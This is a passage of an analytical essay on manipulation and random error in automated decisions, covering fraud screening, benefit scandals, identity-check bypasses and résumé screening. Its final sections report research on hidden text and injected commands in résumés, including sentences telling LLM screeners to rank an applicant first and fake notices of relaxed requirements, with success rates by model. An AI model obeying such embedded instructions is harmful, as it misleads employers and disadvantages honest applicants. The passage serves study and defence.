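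| $500 | $50 | 0.33% |
| $50 | $50 | 3.2% |
| $50 | $500 | 25% |
| $50 | $5,000 | 77% |

The fourth premise is true only in the top row, but manipulation can do more harm than random error in the other rows too if there is enough of it. The premise therefore isn't necessary to the argument, though it lowers the break-even point.

Choosing a value for $\alpha$ is hard because people decide whether to attack partly on the basis of $e_a$. Last year's share of manipulated inputs may therefore not hold this year. In the payment example, each attempt brings the ring an average of $720. If a stolen card costs $20, the ring makes an average of $700 per attempt and has good reason to make more attempts.

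This also helps the operator. If the bank cuts the pass rate from 80% to 2%, each attempt brings in $18 and the ring loses money. With a fixed $\alpha$, the bank's expected loss from 500 attempts is still $9,000, but a ring that cares about money will stop, so the bank will lose nothing. However, if a later update raises the pass rate even slightly, to 3%, the attacks become profitable again because each attempt brings in $27.

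### Opponents who respond to the defence

The term $\alpha\, e_a L_a$ closely resembles the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, which American agencies have used to decide which targets to protect from terrorists. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) lists several objections to the formula, two of which apply directly to a bank or an employer.

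The formula leaves out correlations between its terms. Suppose a filter passes 80% of a fraud ring's payments on the one night in ten when a data feed is down, and 5% on other nights, for an average of 12.5%. A ring that attacks on random nights will average that rate, but one that waits for the outages will get 80% of its payments through.

Cox also objected to assigning probabilities to the actions of intelligent opponents without modelling how they pursue their goals and use what they learn. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, illustrate this with a defender whose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker knows the ranking and, unlike an earthquake, can respond to it. He avoids the top two attacks because the defender will have prepared for them, avoids the bottom two because they probably won't work, and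 chooses the middle one. The attack the experts ranked most likely therefore has no chance of happening.

The problem remains even if the defender keeps the forecast secret. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker can strike one of two port cities. Both sides believe that an attack on port A has a 30% chance of success and an attack on port B a 60% chance. An analyst who assumes that the attacker will choose the better odds puts all the protection at B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work, there is a 40% chance that he learns it wouldn't and attacks A instead, which is unprotected.

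A successful attack kills a million people in an unprotected port, 100,000 in a fully protected one, and 200,000 in either port if the defender divides the protection between the two. Expected deaths are 180,000 if the defender protects only port B and 144,000 if the defender divides the protection. The analyst's probabilities were right given what both sides knew at the start, but the analyst wrongly assumed that the attacker would learn nothing more.

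Brown and Cox add that the defender faces the lowest risk when the attacker can check both plans, because 28% of the time he will find that neither works and won't attack. This seems to understate the risk. There are fewer attacks, but every one succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack is 72%, the same as when he can check only B and higher than the 60% when he can check neither. Similarly, a fall in attempted frauds against a bank might mean that the thieves have learned which ones work.

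Other analysts have defended the formula. Ezell and colleagues, to whom Brown and Cox were replying, held that estimating probabilities for terrorists is not fundamentally different from estimating them for natural hazards. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) also accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a suitable framework for breaking risk into parts. The formula and the break-even condition are both useful as lists of what to estimate, but problems arise when an operator holds one term constant while changing another.

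Cox recommends a two-level calculation. The defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence that does best against that response. Suppose the ring sends its 500 payments through petrol stations, and the bank can afford to secure either those or online shops. With a fixed $\alpha$, securing the petrol stations appears to save the whole $360,000. But if the ring can move online and get half its payments through, it will still steal $225,000, so the bank should expect to save $135,000. This calculation requires some knowledge of the ring's other options, which the bank often won't have. Brown and Cox suggest choosing the defence whose worst plausible outcome is least bad, which requires only a range of possibilities.

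### Sellers who accept only the overbids

People can also profit from a system's errors without causing them. Suppose a company uses an algorithm to make offers on houses. The offers are right on average, but individual offers are too high or too low by a typical amount of $20,000. The owners know what their houses are worth and accept only offers that are at least that high. The company then buys half the houses it bids on, and if its errors follow a bell curve, it overpays for them by an average of

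$$\$20{,}000 \times \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx \$16{,}000$$

The algorithm's average error across all offers is still zero, but owners turn down the offers that are too low, so the company is left with the errors that make it overpay. This isn't manipulation, because the owners have changed nothing about their houses. An owner who painted over a damp wall before the company took photographs would be manipulating the algorithm.

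Economists call this adverse selection. Stanford economist Amit Seru describes it to the university's business school in terms of good houses ("peaches") and flawed ones ("lemons"). If the algorithm can't tell them apart and offers an average price for both, owners of good houses will refuse and owners of flawed ones will gladly accept. Sellers also value a quick sale and may accept somewhat less than their house is worth, which gives a buying company room to make money. That room shrinks as the company's estimates vary more.

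Zillow, an American property website, tried this business on a large scale. Its Zillow Offers programme used a home-value algorithm to buy houses quickly and resell them. In November 2021 the company announced that it was closing the programme. The business-school case *Zillow Offers' “Volatile Error Rate”* (2022), by Lichtendahl and Boatright, gives losses of roughly $500 million and names adverse selection as "one possible reason" for the failure. Full Stack Economics' *How Zillow's homebuying scheme lost $881 million* goes further, arguing that buying by formula virtually guaranteed that Zillow would end up with the houses it had overvalued most.

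A simpler explanation, that Zillow was bidding too much in general, fits the evidence at least as well. A Bank of America analysis of more than 300 of its houses, which Kahn reported in *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (2021), found large overpayments in some markets. In Phoenix, one of the largest markets for this kind of business, Zillow sped up its purchases while competitors were slowing theirs, according to the National Association of Realtors. Those competitors presumably faced adverse selection too.

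The best clue is the share of offers that sellers accepted. *Free exchange*, an economics column, quotes a shareholder letter in which Zillow's chief executive blamed "higher-than anticipated conversion rates" for part of the problem. A former employee claimed that Zillow wanted about 50% of owners to accept and that as many as 74% had done so in recent months. In the simple model above, sellers accept 50% of offers when the offers are right on average. To reach 74%, the company would have to bid about $13,000 too much on average, which would raise its average overpayment from about $16,000 to about $22,000. So if the employee was right, selection alone probably doesn't explain the losses, though selection would have made the general overbidding more expensive.

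### False accusations without an attacker

Some of the worst documented harm from automated decisions occurred without anyone manipulating the system. In 2013 Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits. When MiDAS found a discrepancy between a claimant's records and an employer's, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), MiDAS treated claimants as fraudsters by default if they didn't answer within 10 or 14 days. It did the same if they ticked certain boxes, even if they also stated that they hadn't intentionally given false information.

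The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the amount, and could take it from wages and tax refunds. It billed one claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. She hadn't answered a questionnaire that the agency had posted to her online account nearly a year after she stopped claiming. She admitted in court that she had been deleting the agency's emails.

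MiDAS is a poor example of machine learning because it followed "logic trees", fixed rules that the agency had supplied. The court called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Its false accusations still fit the definition of random error, since nobody chose the inputs to produce them.

People often say that 93% of its accusations were wrong. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, repeats the figure. It comes from an early review of only some of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported at the time. The agency later reviewed 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and hadn't appealed, and published the results in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

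| How the agency reached its finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Both together | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The corrected figures are still terrible. They also show that sending cases to a person helped less than one would hope, perhaps because staff could decide cases using the same logic trees. The system's main failure was treating mistakes as fraud. In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to deceive anyone.

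An 85% reversal rate covers only the people the system accused, so the error rate across all claims can still be low. If MiDAS had screened two million claims, for example, 34,200 false accusations would be an error rate of 1.7%.

The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million for these errors, or only about $470 for each reversed finding. But refunds don't make up for a ruined credit record or a lost home. Gilman reports that more than a thousand of the accused declared bankruptcy and that others lost out on jobs and housing. More than eight years after the agency switched off the automatic findings, a class action added $20 million, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

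The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did involve a learned model, which the Dutch tax authority used to score benefit applications. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. Its few dozen indicators included whether the applicant had a second nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) defines the score as the risk that an application was inaccurate. Like Michigan's agency, the Dutch authorities then treated many of these applicants as fraudsters.

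A civil servant had to review each application the model flagged, but received no explanation for the high score. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) also describes a "discriminatory loop", in which the model kept adapting to experience and flagged people without Dutch nationality more often. Random errors can therefore reinforce themselves through later data, much as successful exploits can.

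According to a 2022 news report in the AI Incident Database, Dutch authorities pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty by demanding huge repayments, and more than a thousand children went into foster care. Some victims killed themselves, and the Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair. The model caused only part of this harm, because officials decided how to treat the people it flagged. A wrong score may do little harm if it leads only to a request for a missing receipt.

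These systems are still in use. Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and training data of another learned model, which a large European city used to decide which welfare recipients to investigate. The model led to investigations of hundreds of people a year. Michigan now uses generative AI to read cases for its food-benefit programme, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). State officials say all applications are subject to review.

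### When random error is the greater danger

The Michigan and Dutch cases are hard to fit into the break-even condition because the condition doesn't specify whose losses count. Suppose people manipulate 1% of the claims a benefits agency receives, 60% of these pass, and each one that passes costs the agency $2,000. Manipulation then costs an average of $12 per claim received. The agency also wrongly accuses 2% of the other claimants. If it counts only the $100 it spends on each wrongful case, random error costs about $2 per claim, and manipulation appears to be about six times as costly. If it instead counts the harm to the people accused, at $10,000 per false accusation, random error costs $198 per claim, more than 16 times as much as manipulation.

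A bank that blocks an honest payment may lose a customer, so it has some reason to avoid such mistakes. A person who depends on unemployment benefits can't take her business elsewhere, and an agency that looks only at its own budget will tend to put too much effort into catching fraud and too little into preventing false accusations. Random error is also more likely to be the greater danger when its victims can't easily appeal, because the errors then go uncorrected, and when one wrong decision triggers several others. In Michigan, for example, the system penalized a claimant over an unanswered questionnaire and then took money from the claimant's wages.

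Manipulation matters little when few people attempt it or when success does little damage. If a charity uses a model to allocate free museum tickets, the model does more harm by repeatedly overlooking one neighbourhood than people do by exaggerating their interest in museums.

The balance between false accusations and missed fraud can shift quickly within a single institution when the rewards for fraud change. During the pandemic, a federal programme added $600 to the weekly unemployment benefit, and benefit systems moved entirely online. Michigan's unemployment agency, which a few years earlier had been refunding people it had falsely accused, lost as much as $8.5 billion to fraudulent claims, according to Michigan Public (2021).

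## Fraud and identity screening

Banks, payment companies and benefit agencies screen for fraud in much the same way. A model scores each payment or claim for how suspicious it looks. The system approves those below one threshold and blocks those above a higher one, and a person reviews the cases in between. The operator often finds out only weeks later whether a decision was right, usually because a customer complains. A fraudster who studies this process can exploit every step.

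### From a score to a label

Some of the features used to compute a fraud score describe the payment itself, such as its amount and time. Others summarise the customer's history, such as how much she has spent this week and whether she has paid this recipient before. Features based on history are harder to exploit, because a thief can choose the amount and time but can't change the history. If he has only stolen a card, he usually doesn't know the history either.

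The thresholds depend partly on staffing. In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Carminati, Santini and colleagues assumed that a bank's analysts could inspect about 1% of each month's transactions, so they set each detector to flag the most suspicious 1%. A large number of crude attacks can use up a fixed inspection limit like this, letting through less obvious attacks that the analysts would have caught on a normal day.

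Software screens most payments without human review, so a fraudulent payment can look absurd to a person as long as it gets past the software. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) point out in *FRAUD-RLA* that this makes the fraudster's job easier than that of someone attacking an image-recognition system, whose altered pictures usually have to look normal to a human viewer.

A fraudulent payment that passes screening stays in the records as honest until the cardholder disputes it. The bank then reverses the payment (a chargeback) and corrects the label. Suppose a ring sends 50 payments a day and cardholders dispute each one 30 days later. By the first dispute, the records list 1,500 of the ring's payments as honest, and a bank that retrains weekly has updated its model four times on those records. The delay also makes recent fraud rates look too low. If the true rate is 0.10% and only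 60% of the disputes have arrived, the bank will measure 0.06%.

Some frauds never lead to a complaint. A synthetic identity, which combines real and invented details, belongs to nobody who could object.

### Faces and documents

In Shanghai, criminals committed tax fraud by getting past a face-recognition check on a government-run platform for issuing invoices. The check looked for movements such as nodding and blinking as evidence of a live person. According to South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, the group bought personal details and high-definition photographs on the black market, turned the photographs into videos, and found a way to send these to the check in place of the live picture from the phone's camera. A shell company could then issue fake invoices to its clients. Prosecutors charged two people, who had been operating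 since 2018. The article does not mention a fix.

Prosecutors valued the fake invoices at 500 million yuan ($76.2 million). The American research organisation MITRE (2023), which keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS, puts the losses in what is evidently the same case at over $77 million. That probably overstates the damage, because the tax lost through a fake invoice is normally only part of its face value.

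ATLAS also covers a fraud against California's unemployment agency, according to PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing ID.me Identity Verification*. The agency had used a private company, ID.me, to verify claimants' identities since at least October 2020. Between October 2020 and December 2021, Eric Jaklitsch of New Jersey filed at least 180 fraudulent claims using stolen identities. The U.S. Department of Justice's *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison* reports that he sought over $7.5 million and caused losses of at least $3.4 million.

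FindBiometrics' *California Identity System Failed to Recognize Fraudster in a Wig* reported that a fraudster used fake driving licences and a red wig. According to the blog Frank on Fraud, he wore similar disguises in the licence photographs and in the selfies he submitted. The face comparison may therefore have worked as intended, since the selfie and the licence showed the same man. The weakness was that he wasn't the person named on the licence. A more accurate face-matching model would still have approved him, with more confidence.

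Jaklitsch wore a crude disguise of a puffy wig and a beard, whatever the age or sex of the person whose identity he was using. Anyone who compared the applications would probably have noticed. He also reused phone numbers and a postal address. ID.me eventually identified him through an internal investigation and referred the case to federal law enforcement. His sentence of six years and nine months also covered a separate fraud involving business loans. Early reports put his takings at about $900,000 from at least 68 approved claims, but the known loss nearly quadrupled as the case went on.

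*AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (OECD, 2025) describes a man in Nanjing who bought the personal data of 1.95 million people and used face-swapping software to get past a financial platform's facial recognition. He entered 23 accounts and stole 15,996 yuan, about 700 yuan from each. He received a sentence of four and a half years. The number of stolen records would have been a very poor basis for estimating the damage.

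A successful test attack provides even less evidence about losses. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) describes an ATLAS case study in which a team from the biometrics company iProov passed a mobile identity check under a false identity. The team used widely available tools, so many other people could presumably try the same attack, but the team worked in a test environment and stole nothing.

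### Bonuses for empty accounts

In 2021 the payments company PayPal, which aimed to reach 750 million active accounts by 2025, gave new customers $5 or $10 for opening an account. PayPal wanted customers, but opening an account was enough to earn the reward. Finextra's *PayPal reveals 4.5 million accounts were ‘illegitimate’, shares plummet* reports that bot farms, which use software to open accounts in bulk, created many of the accounts. In February 2022 PayPal said that it had closed 4.5 million accounts. It also abandoned its target and began overhauling its marketing, according to Bloomberg Law's *PayPal Gets Stung by ‘Bad Actors,’ Shuts 4.5 Million Accounts* (2022).

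The Paypers' *PayPal identifies 4.5 million illegitimate accounts* (2022) reports a total of 426 million accounts, of which the closed accounts were only about 1%. But PayPal had added 120 million customers over the previous two years, and if all the bad accounts dated from that period, they made up nearly 4% of the new ones. Checking all of PayPal's accounts together would have understated the problem in the group that the reward attracted.

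If each closed account collected one reward, PayPal paid out between $22.5 million and $45 million. Its shares fell by about 25%, but the company had also reported disappointing profits and forecast slower growth, so the bots can't explain the whole fall. The reports don't describe the screening that the accounts passed, so the case is better evidence that an easily faked proxy attracts fraud than that any particular model was weak.

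### Testing stolen cards

Criminals who buy a list of stolen cards don't know which ones still work. They find out by card testing, in which a program tries to make a tiny payment with each card or save it on a website. When a fraud filter misses a payment of a few cents, the criminal learns that the card works. That information is worth much more than the payment, because the criminal can sell a working card to someone who will use it for larger purchases.

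Stripe, which processes payments for other businesses, tracked a wave of card-testing attacks between February and August 2022. At the peak, its fraud filter, Radar, blocked more than 20 million attempts a day. Card testing had grown more than a hundredfold since 2019. Merchants pay a fee on every transaction and face further charges when cardholders dispute one. Stripe says an attack can bankrupt a small merchant within hours, but it gives no total for the losses.

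Stripe's engineers cut the time needed to release an updated model from a day or two to an hour, and they added dozens of limits on how many requests a sender could make in a short period. They also built a model to recognise individual card tests. They first had to find a way to label past tests accurately, because the card networks supply no such labels. Stripe says these changes halved the number of successful attacks without blocking a larger share of honest payments.

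In 2025 Stripe reported that its earlier models had reduced card testing by 80% over two years. It then introduced a model trained on tens of billions of transactions, which raised the detection rate for attacks on large businesses by 64%. The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model* gives the rates as 59% before and 97% after, which is also a 64% increase. If both accounts describe the same result, the earlier models were still missing about four in ten attacks on large businesses after two years of progress elsewhere.

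Card testing is harder to spot at large businesses. A thousand card tests in a day would stand out at a shop that normally takes 200 payments, but they make up only 0.1% of the traffic at one that takes a million. Stripe's new model has had impressive success at detecting these attacks on large businesses, though Stripe sells the product and reported the figures itself. It can also calculate a detection rate only from attacks that it eventually found out about.

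### Two experiments on fraud detectors

Few companies would let outsiders attack their fraud filters, so researchers have built their own. *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018) used data from one of Italy's largest banks to show that fraudsters could disguise fraud as a customer's usual behaviour. A later study by Carminati and colleagues tested six detectors and counted the money stolen.

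The researchers used two sets of real, anonymised transactions from one banking group. The later set covered 58,481 customers and 470,801 transactions between October 2014 and February 2015. It contained no known frauds, so the researchers worked with banking experts to add simulated ones based on typical attacks. They trained the detectors on the first four months of data and attacked them using the February data.

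The simulated fraudster already controls his victims' accounts and can see a month of their past transactions. He knows nothing about the bank's detector, so he trains a substitute on some older bank records and sends only the transfers that the substitute accepts. The table shows the results when he attempted five transfers of €15,000 from each of 320 customers.

| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Adapted frauds missed | Victims for whom the bank detected the attack | Money stolen |
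|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.8% | 62% | 68% | €8.1 million |
| XGBoost | 6.4% | 87% | 26% | €13.4 million |
| Active learning | 10.3% | 84% | 36% | €11.8 million |
| Neural network | 13.3% | 88% | 22% | €14.0 million |
| Logistic regression | 53.8% | 98% | 5% | €16.2 million |
| Banksealer | 88.5% | 75% | 26% | €11.7 million |

The random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, did best in every column, but its miss rate still rose from under 4% to 62%. The two miss rates come from different sets of frauds, which also differed in size, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of the disguise alone. These differences probably explain why Banksealer, a system the bank used, caught more of the adapted frauds than the ordinary ones.

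Banksealer was 98.4% accurate on ordinary data but missed nearly nine frauds in ten. Approving every transaction would have been 99.3% accurate, since the published figures imply that only about 0.74% were fraudulent. However, the researchers couldn't tune Banksealer as they tuned the others, and the bank's analysts had set it up mainly to treat foreign transactions as suspicious.

The fraudster gained more from a few large transfers than from many small ones, which give the bank more chances to notice the fraud. Against the random forest, a plan to make twenty transfers of €2,500 brought in about €8,100 per victim, and the bank detected the attack on 93% of victims. A plan to make five transfers of €15,000 brought in about €25,300 per victim, and the detection rate fell to 68%.

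Carminati and colleagues also tested a fraudster with a perfect copy of the detector. He was never detected, because he sent only transfers that he knew would pass. But this knowledge did not always increase the amount he stole from customers protected by the random forest. With five transfers of €15,000 per victim, he took €7.7 million, slightly less than the fraudster who knew nothing about the detector. With twenty transfers of €2,500, full knowledge raised the total from about €650,000 to €1.6 million. Under both plans, he had to give up more than 60% of the transfers he wanted to make.

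The researchers doubt that criminals could easily carry out the attack, since banks guard their records closely and a fraudster without a perfect copy runs a high risk of detection. Lunghi and colleagues tested a fraudster who has no bank records and can't see a card's history. He learns through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and comes to favour those that bring a reward, in this case an accepted payment. Every test is a real attempt, so he risks losing a card each time.

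One test used simulated payments and two detectors, a random forest and a neural network, that were each 89% accurate. The random forest missed 18% of ordinary frauds and the neural network 19%. A fraudster then made 4,000 attempts without being able to see or change any of the features based on the customer's or the shop's history. The random forest let through 28% of these attempts and the neural network 97%, a difference that a bank could not have predicted from the detectors' accuracy or the share of ordinary frauds they missed.

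Another test used about 250,000 real card transactions that European customers made in September 2013. The random forest missed 9% of ordinary frauds and the neural network missed 10%. When a simulated fraudster controlled only a quarter of the features, 64% of his 4,000 attempts got past the random forest and 96% got past the neural network. The rates were already 46% and 88% over his first 300 attempts. However, the dataset's publishers had disguised what most of the features meant, so the researchers had to choose at random which ones he controlled.

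Lunghi and colleagues measured success by the number of frauds, so a payment of one euro counted as much as a payment of a thousand. They say their program poses no immediate threat to real systems, partly because a bank may raise an alarm when somebody attempts fraud too often. The comparison between the detectors is more useful than the exact success rates, and in both studies the random forest resisted attack better than the neural network.

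### Do layers and retraining contain the damage?

A bank's fraud team could fairly object that these experiments attack a static detector with few other defenses behind it. Real systems combine rules, models, limits on attempts and human investigators, and their operators keep retraining them. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) supports part of this objection, noting that researchers have developed most attacks against static systems, while many real ones process a continuous stream of data.

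There is good evidence that these defences help. Stripe's engineers halved the number of card tests that got through. ID.me's investigators stopped Jaklitsch after its automated check had failed. Even the random forest in Carminati's experiment, with no retraining and no second layer, detected most attacks at some point. In a U.S. Department of Justice press release from June 2026, the head of California's unemployment agency said the agency had recovered more than $6 billion and that over 99% of its payments now involved no criminal fraud. Better screening may explain only part of that last figure, because the pandemic programme that attracted so many fraudsters has ended.

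Several layers of screening give less protection when one trick can defeat more than one of them. If three checks each miss 20% of frauds independently, only 0.8% get past all three. If fraudsters find a disguise that always defeats two of the checks, only the third can stop them, and 20% get through. Jaklitsch used the same wig for his licence and his selfie, so the two were not independent evidence.

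The benefit of frequent retraining depends on how quickly labels arrive. If a bank retrains its model every hour but labels take a month to arrive, the model learns about last month's fraud and may also learn to accept this month's. In a master's thesis, Ventura studied fraudsters who deliberately exploit this delay by making fraudulent transactions that enter the next training set labeled as legitimate. Stripe could benefit from fast retraining because its engineers had found a way to label card tests without waiting for the card networks.

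These defences seem most effective against attacks that need many attempts, such as card testing, because each attempt can trigger a limit on requests or give the operator another example to learn from. The defences are probably weaker against someone who commits a few large thefts and stops before the first complaint arrives.

Public figures can't show how often attackers get past fraud screening. Companies have reason to keep their error rates secret, since a high rate would attract thieves and alarm customers. When they publish results, they often give only the size of an improvement. Stripe, for example, said it halved the number of successful attacks, which could mean that the share getting through fell from 2% to 1% or from 40% to 20%. Prosecutors describe the frauds that investigators discovered, which leaves out failed attempts and thefts that nobody noticed.

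Comparing manipulation with random error requires figures for the losses from each. The Justice Department's account of the ID.me fraud includes a reasonably firm figure for what one man stole, but not the number of genuine claimants the same identity check turned away.

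## Hiring

An employer gets much less feedback on its hiring software than a bank gets on its fraud filter, because cardholders usually report the frauds that the filter misses. The employer learns something about the people it interviews and almost nothing about the hundreds its software ranked too low to interview. Its records don't clearly show the software's random errors or applicants' manipulation of it.

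### What the software reads

Most applicants send a PDF, which stores each page as instructions for drawing letters in a given position, font, size and colour. The recruiter sees the page those instructions produce, but screening software usually works from text that an extraction program collects from the file. The program ignores colour, so the software receives white letters on a white background like any others. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) explains that this manipulation only requires text that survives extraction but is invisible on the page.

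A program called a parser sorts a résumé's text into fields such as skills, past jobs and education. Many systems match keywords in these fields against the job's requirements. Increasingly, a language model also compares the résumé with the job description and gives a score or a verdict. The recruiter typically starts at the top of the resulting ranked list.

One common way to score a match is to turn the job description $J$ and the résumé $R$ into lists of numbers and compute their cosine similarity:

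$$\cos(J, R) = \frac{J \cdot R}{\|J\|\,\|R\|}$$

Suppose the numbers are counts of the words "Python", "SQL" and "accounting". The job description mentions Python and SQL once each, which gives (1, 1, 0). An accountant's résumé mentions SQL once and accounting twice, which gives (0, 1, 2) and a similarity of 0.32. If she hides the words "Python Python SQL" in white text at the bottom of the résumé, her counts become (2, 2, 2) and the similarity rises to 0.82.

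### Hidden text in 196,682 résumés

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for prompt injections in real résumés from hireEZ, a company that sells recruitment software. One dataset held 83,277 résumés from hireEZ's applicant-matching product, dating from July 2024 to November 2025. The other held 113,405 from several employers' applicant-tracking systems, going back to July 2019. One researcher works for hireEZ, and the company has built both the study's detectors into its products, so it benefits if employers think the problem is widespread.

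The first detector runs four checks on each piece of text. It looks for tiny fonts, for text close in colour to its background, for areas of the page with almost no variation in brightness, and for areas with almost no ink. Closeness in colour is the distance

$$\sqrt{(r_1 - r_2)^2 + (g_1 - g_2)^2 + (b_1 - b_2)^2}$$

between the red, green and blue values of the text and the background, each on a scale from 0 to 255. A distance below 15 counts as suspicious. White text on a very pale grey, with all three values at 250, scores 8.7. A language model then judges whether each suspicious excerpt is an attempt at manipulation or an accident, such as a fragment of a watermark.

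The second detector uses a model that can read images to compare the finished pages with the extracted text and find words that appear only in the text. 93% of its flags were correct, compared with 86% for the first detector, but it took 25 seconds per résumé instead of just over one. Zhang and colleagues used the faster detector for their main count.

The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. The researchers call this a lower bound because the detector may have missed some, but false alarms inflate the count. If 14% of the flags were wrong in both datasets, the detector found hidden manipulation in about 0.9% of résumés. To look for misses, the researchers checked 100 résumés that both detectors had passed and found none. With so small a sample, up to 3% of the passed résumés could contain hidden text, so the true rate could be as high as about 4%.

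In the applicant-tracking data, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and returned to its earlier range, at 0.67%, in the second half of 2025. The study's abstract nevertheless says that prevalence "has increased noticeably". The estimated number of such résumés in hireEZ's matching product kept growing because the number of applications grew faster than the rate fell. Clubic's *Des candidats cachent des instructions dans leur CV pour piéger les IA* reports a sevenfold increase between mid-2024 and the end of 2025. That can't be the share of résumés, which fell in both datasets.

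Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants became more cautious as employers noticed the practice. The same fall would appear if some applicants had found ways to hide text from the detector.

More than 90% of the hidden text was skills, work experience or requirements copied from the job posting. Commands to the software, such as "Hire Me", appeared in only about one résumé in 1,400. Black Enterprise's *Job Seekers Use Hidden Resume Prompts To Outsmart AI Screeners* (2026) describes all the hidden text as instructions, which overstates the number of commands more than tenfold. The applicants who used commands wrote them in plain language. None used the near-gibberish strings that researchers generate by computer, which fits Apruzzese's argument that real attackers prefer simple tactics.

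Hidden keywords were also common before employers used language models for screening. They defeat detectors built to find commands because a hidden list of skills looks exactly like an ordinary one once a program has extracted it. Zhang and colleagues tried three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained hidden text. Two detectors missed 93 and 95 of the 100, and the third caught 87 but also flagged more than 9,000 résumés without hidden text. The test was somewhat unfair to the three, since it included only hidden text that both of the study's own detectors had already found, but two of them missed so much that the conclusion doesn't depend on a precise comparison.

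The study doesn't measure whether hidden text helped anyone, because the résumés came without hiring decisions and the researchers chose not to run attacks on live systems. Evidence about the text's effects has to come from experiments.

### One added sentence

*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how two language models ranked ten invented applicants for an IT support job. In one pool, all ten had five years of experience, the minimum for the job. In the other, half had ten years and half had five. The researchers added one sentence to one résumé, either praising the applicant as "exceptionally well-qualified" or telling the model to rate the applicant above all the others, whatever the résumé contained. They compared the résumé's rank before and after the change over 100 rounds, with the résumés in random order.

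| Model | Applicant with the added sentence | Praise: places gained | Praise: rounds improved | Command: places gained | Command: rounds improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | One of ten equals | 4.2 | 86% | 4.1 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Weaker, mixed pool | 3.0 | 41% | 6.5 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Stronger, mixed pool | 1.5 | 59% | 2.0 | 79% |
| GPT-4o-mini | One of ten equals | 0.6 | 7% | 2.4 | 60% |
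| GPT-4o-mini | Weaker, mixed pool | 0.0 | 7% | 2.6 | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Stronger, mixed pool | 0.1 | 14% | 1.0 | 49% |

DeepSeek's rank gains are close to the largest possible. Ten equal applicants have an average rank of 5.5, so an applicant can gain at most 4.5 places on average. If the model otherwise ranks the mixed pool by experience, a weaker applicant starts in 8th place on average and can gain an average of at most 7 places. The command therefore put a weaker applicant at or near the top almost every time.

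The benefit shrank as more applicants used the same sentence. Part of this is simple arithmetic, because a ranking has only one first place. If $k$ of $N$ equal applicants add the sentence and it always lifts them above the rest, they share the top $k$ places, and the average gain is

$$\frac{N+1}{2} - \frac{k+1}{2} = \frac{N-k}{2}$$

Adding the sentence to a résumé moves an applicant up 4.5 places when one applicant in ten does it, one place when eight do, and none when all ten do. In the experiment, the benefit had almost disappeared once about eight in ten résumés contained the sentence.

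Employers can't count on saturation yet. If 1% of applicants hide text, one who does so in a pool of ten has a better than 90% chance of being the only one. Saturation also depends on the screener ranking applicants against one another. If it accepts everyone who scores above a fixed threshold, a trick that works for one applicant can work for all of them at once.

Baxi and colleagues used short, tidy résumés that differed in little besides experience, so the added sentence competed with few other signals. The sentence was also ordinary text that a recruiter would have seen. The experiment ended with the ranking, and nobody drew up a shortlist.

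### Invented experience and false job requirements

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, tested hidden text, including the kinds that applicants use most. Using 150 pairs of real LinkedIn profiles and job postings, they had language models rate each candidate as "not a match", "potential match" or "strong match". They then hid one of four things in the profile: a command, invented work experience, a list of keywords, or a notice that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements. They counted an attack as successful if the candidate moved up at least one category.

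| Model | Command | Invented experience | Keywords | Relaxed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 28.9% | 13.5% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 19.2% | 8.3% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6% | 40.0% | 6.6% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 20.6% | 16.6% | 9.1% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% | 97.1% | 93.7% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.6% | 99.6% | 82.4% | 99.5% |

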